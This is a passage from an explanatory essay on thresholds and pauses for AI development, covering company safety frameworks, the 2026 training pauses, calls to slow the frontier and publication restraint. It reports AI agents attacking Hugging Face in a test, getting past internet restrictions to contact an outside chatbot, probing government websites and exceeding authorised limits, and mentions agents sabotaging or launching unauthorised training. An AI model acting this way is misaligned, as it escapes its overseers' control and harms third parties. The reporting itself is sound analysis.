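The differences matter now that progress has sped up at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold but close to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. The comparison with Anthropic's threshold is loose, because METR measured the speedup against the company's own progress before October 2025, while the threshold uses the average for 2018–2024.

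In most cases, crossing a threshold requires better security or safeguards, not slower research. At its highest level, however, OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In August OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 thresholds may not last.

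Clymer and colleagues suggest two thresholds. A company reaches the lower one when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to the number of staff times the speed-up from AI, this happens once AI more than doubles their output. The required speed-up is lower if research depends heavily on chips, because losing half the staff would then reduce output by less than half. Some companies may already have reached this threshold, but their own surveys are too unreliable to establish whether they have.

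Clymer and colleagues want developers by then to understand how their AI systems are trained and tested, even when agents do most of the work. They also want tools to detect an agent starting an unauthorised training run. Staff who no longer understood the training process could miss sabotage by an agent, or an error that spread from one model to the next.

Their higher threshold concerns speed directly and applies when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run. Before AI reaches that threshold, developers should tell their governments quickly about new dangers and protect their software against the most capable attackers, including the developers' own AI systems. Such reports would fill a gap that existed in 2025, when the American and British AI institutes examined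 models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally.

Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as nonbinding communication tools and say that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. Even a company that started when the paper appeared in April 2025 would not be ready before spring 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher that same year.

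### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted reinforcement learning because of how their models had behaved. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company then spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In a training environment, a model practises tasks and receives rewards, often with access to software tools.

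In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got past internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

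The paused technique probably has both effects, but the companies were responding to dangerous behaviour, not trying to slow the field. A two-week pause at one company delays general intelligence by about two weeks at most, and only if that company would have reached it first and doesn't make up the time. Only the safeguards themselves could cause a longer delay, for instance by permanently limiting what agents can do during training.

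The cases also show why a test based on total compute can miss risks that arise during training. An agent with tools can cause harm before its developer finishes or releases the model, regardless of how much compute the run has used.

### Calls to slow down, and the opposition

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to control its speed deliberately. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

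Evaluators can show that research is speeding up, but only coordination among companies would slow it. If one company slows down alone, the date of general intelligence hardly changes, because its rivals continue. If every company reduced effective compute growth from fifteenfold to about fourfold a year, the remaining wait would double, because two years of growth at the slower rate would match about one year at the faster rate. Each company would need a way to check that the others were complying, and much of the evidence would be in confidential experiments.

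Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. Delaying a particular model addresses its risks but lets each company decide how fast to pursue research.

The American government has opposed slowing AI development. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Auditors could check a company's safeguards without affecting how fast it trains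 new models. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety rules.

European regulators have started to look at the speed of research, though mainly by gathering information. In late August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, some of them about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 16 November the Office presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Act's advisory forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and was considering a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections.

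### What researchers can choose not to publish

Individual researchers can act without waiting for governments or companies. They can practice publication restraint, which means not disclosing a discovery that would make leading models stronger. They can also practice differential development by choosing work that advances safety more than capabilities. Reporting capabilities externalities, the capability gains that come with safety work, would help them judge whether their work had done so.

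Not publishing a method slows the researcher's rivals, but it delays general intelligence only if those rivals would have reached it first. A leading laboratory that keeps a method secret but uses it in its own models still brings general intelligence closer, and would have to leave the method unused to avoid this. Withholding an idea can have a larger effect when the researcher is outside the leading laboratories, because those laboratories might then never learn of it.

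Even then, secrecy delays rivals only until one of them finds the method. DeepSeek took about four months to find the one behind o1. The delay could grow as experiments become too expensive for most rivals.

Withholding details also makes claims about AI harder to check, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment did. Giving the details only to independent evaluators is a compromise, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

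A more basic objection to differential development is that safety and capabilities are too closely connected to separate. Some researchers doubt that anyone can learn to control a system without knowing how it will work, and think that people who avoid building strong models understand them less well. Defenders of restraint reply that people can learn a skill without advancing the field. A student can reproduce known results or test new ideas privately, without publishing any discovery that would strengthen leading models.

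One critic guesses that if the fifth of AI researchers most worried about safety all left capabilities work, progress would slow by only 5% to 10%, because each extra researcher adds less than the last and much of the progress comes from compute. If general intelligence were ten years away, that would delay it by six months to a year. But the laboratories would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous experiment, and those who stayed might take safety researchers less seriously.

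The percentages are guesses. For some safety problems a year could be decisive, as in Soares's example of research that takes 25 years however many people work on it. The argument is also stronger against researchers leaving en masse than against those who stay showing restraint. A researcher at a leading laboratory can object to a training run and also decline to publish a method that would help every other laboratory.
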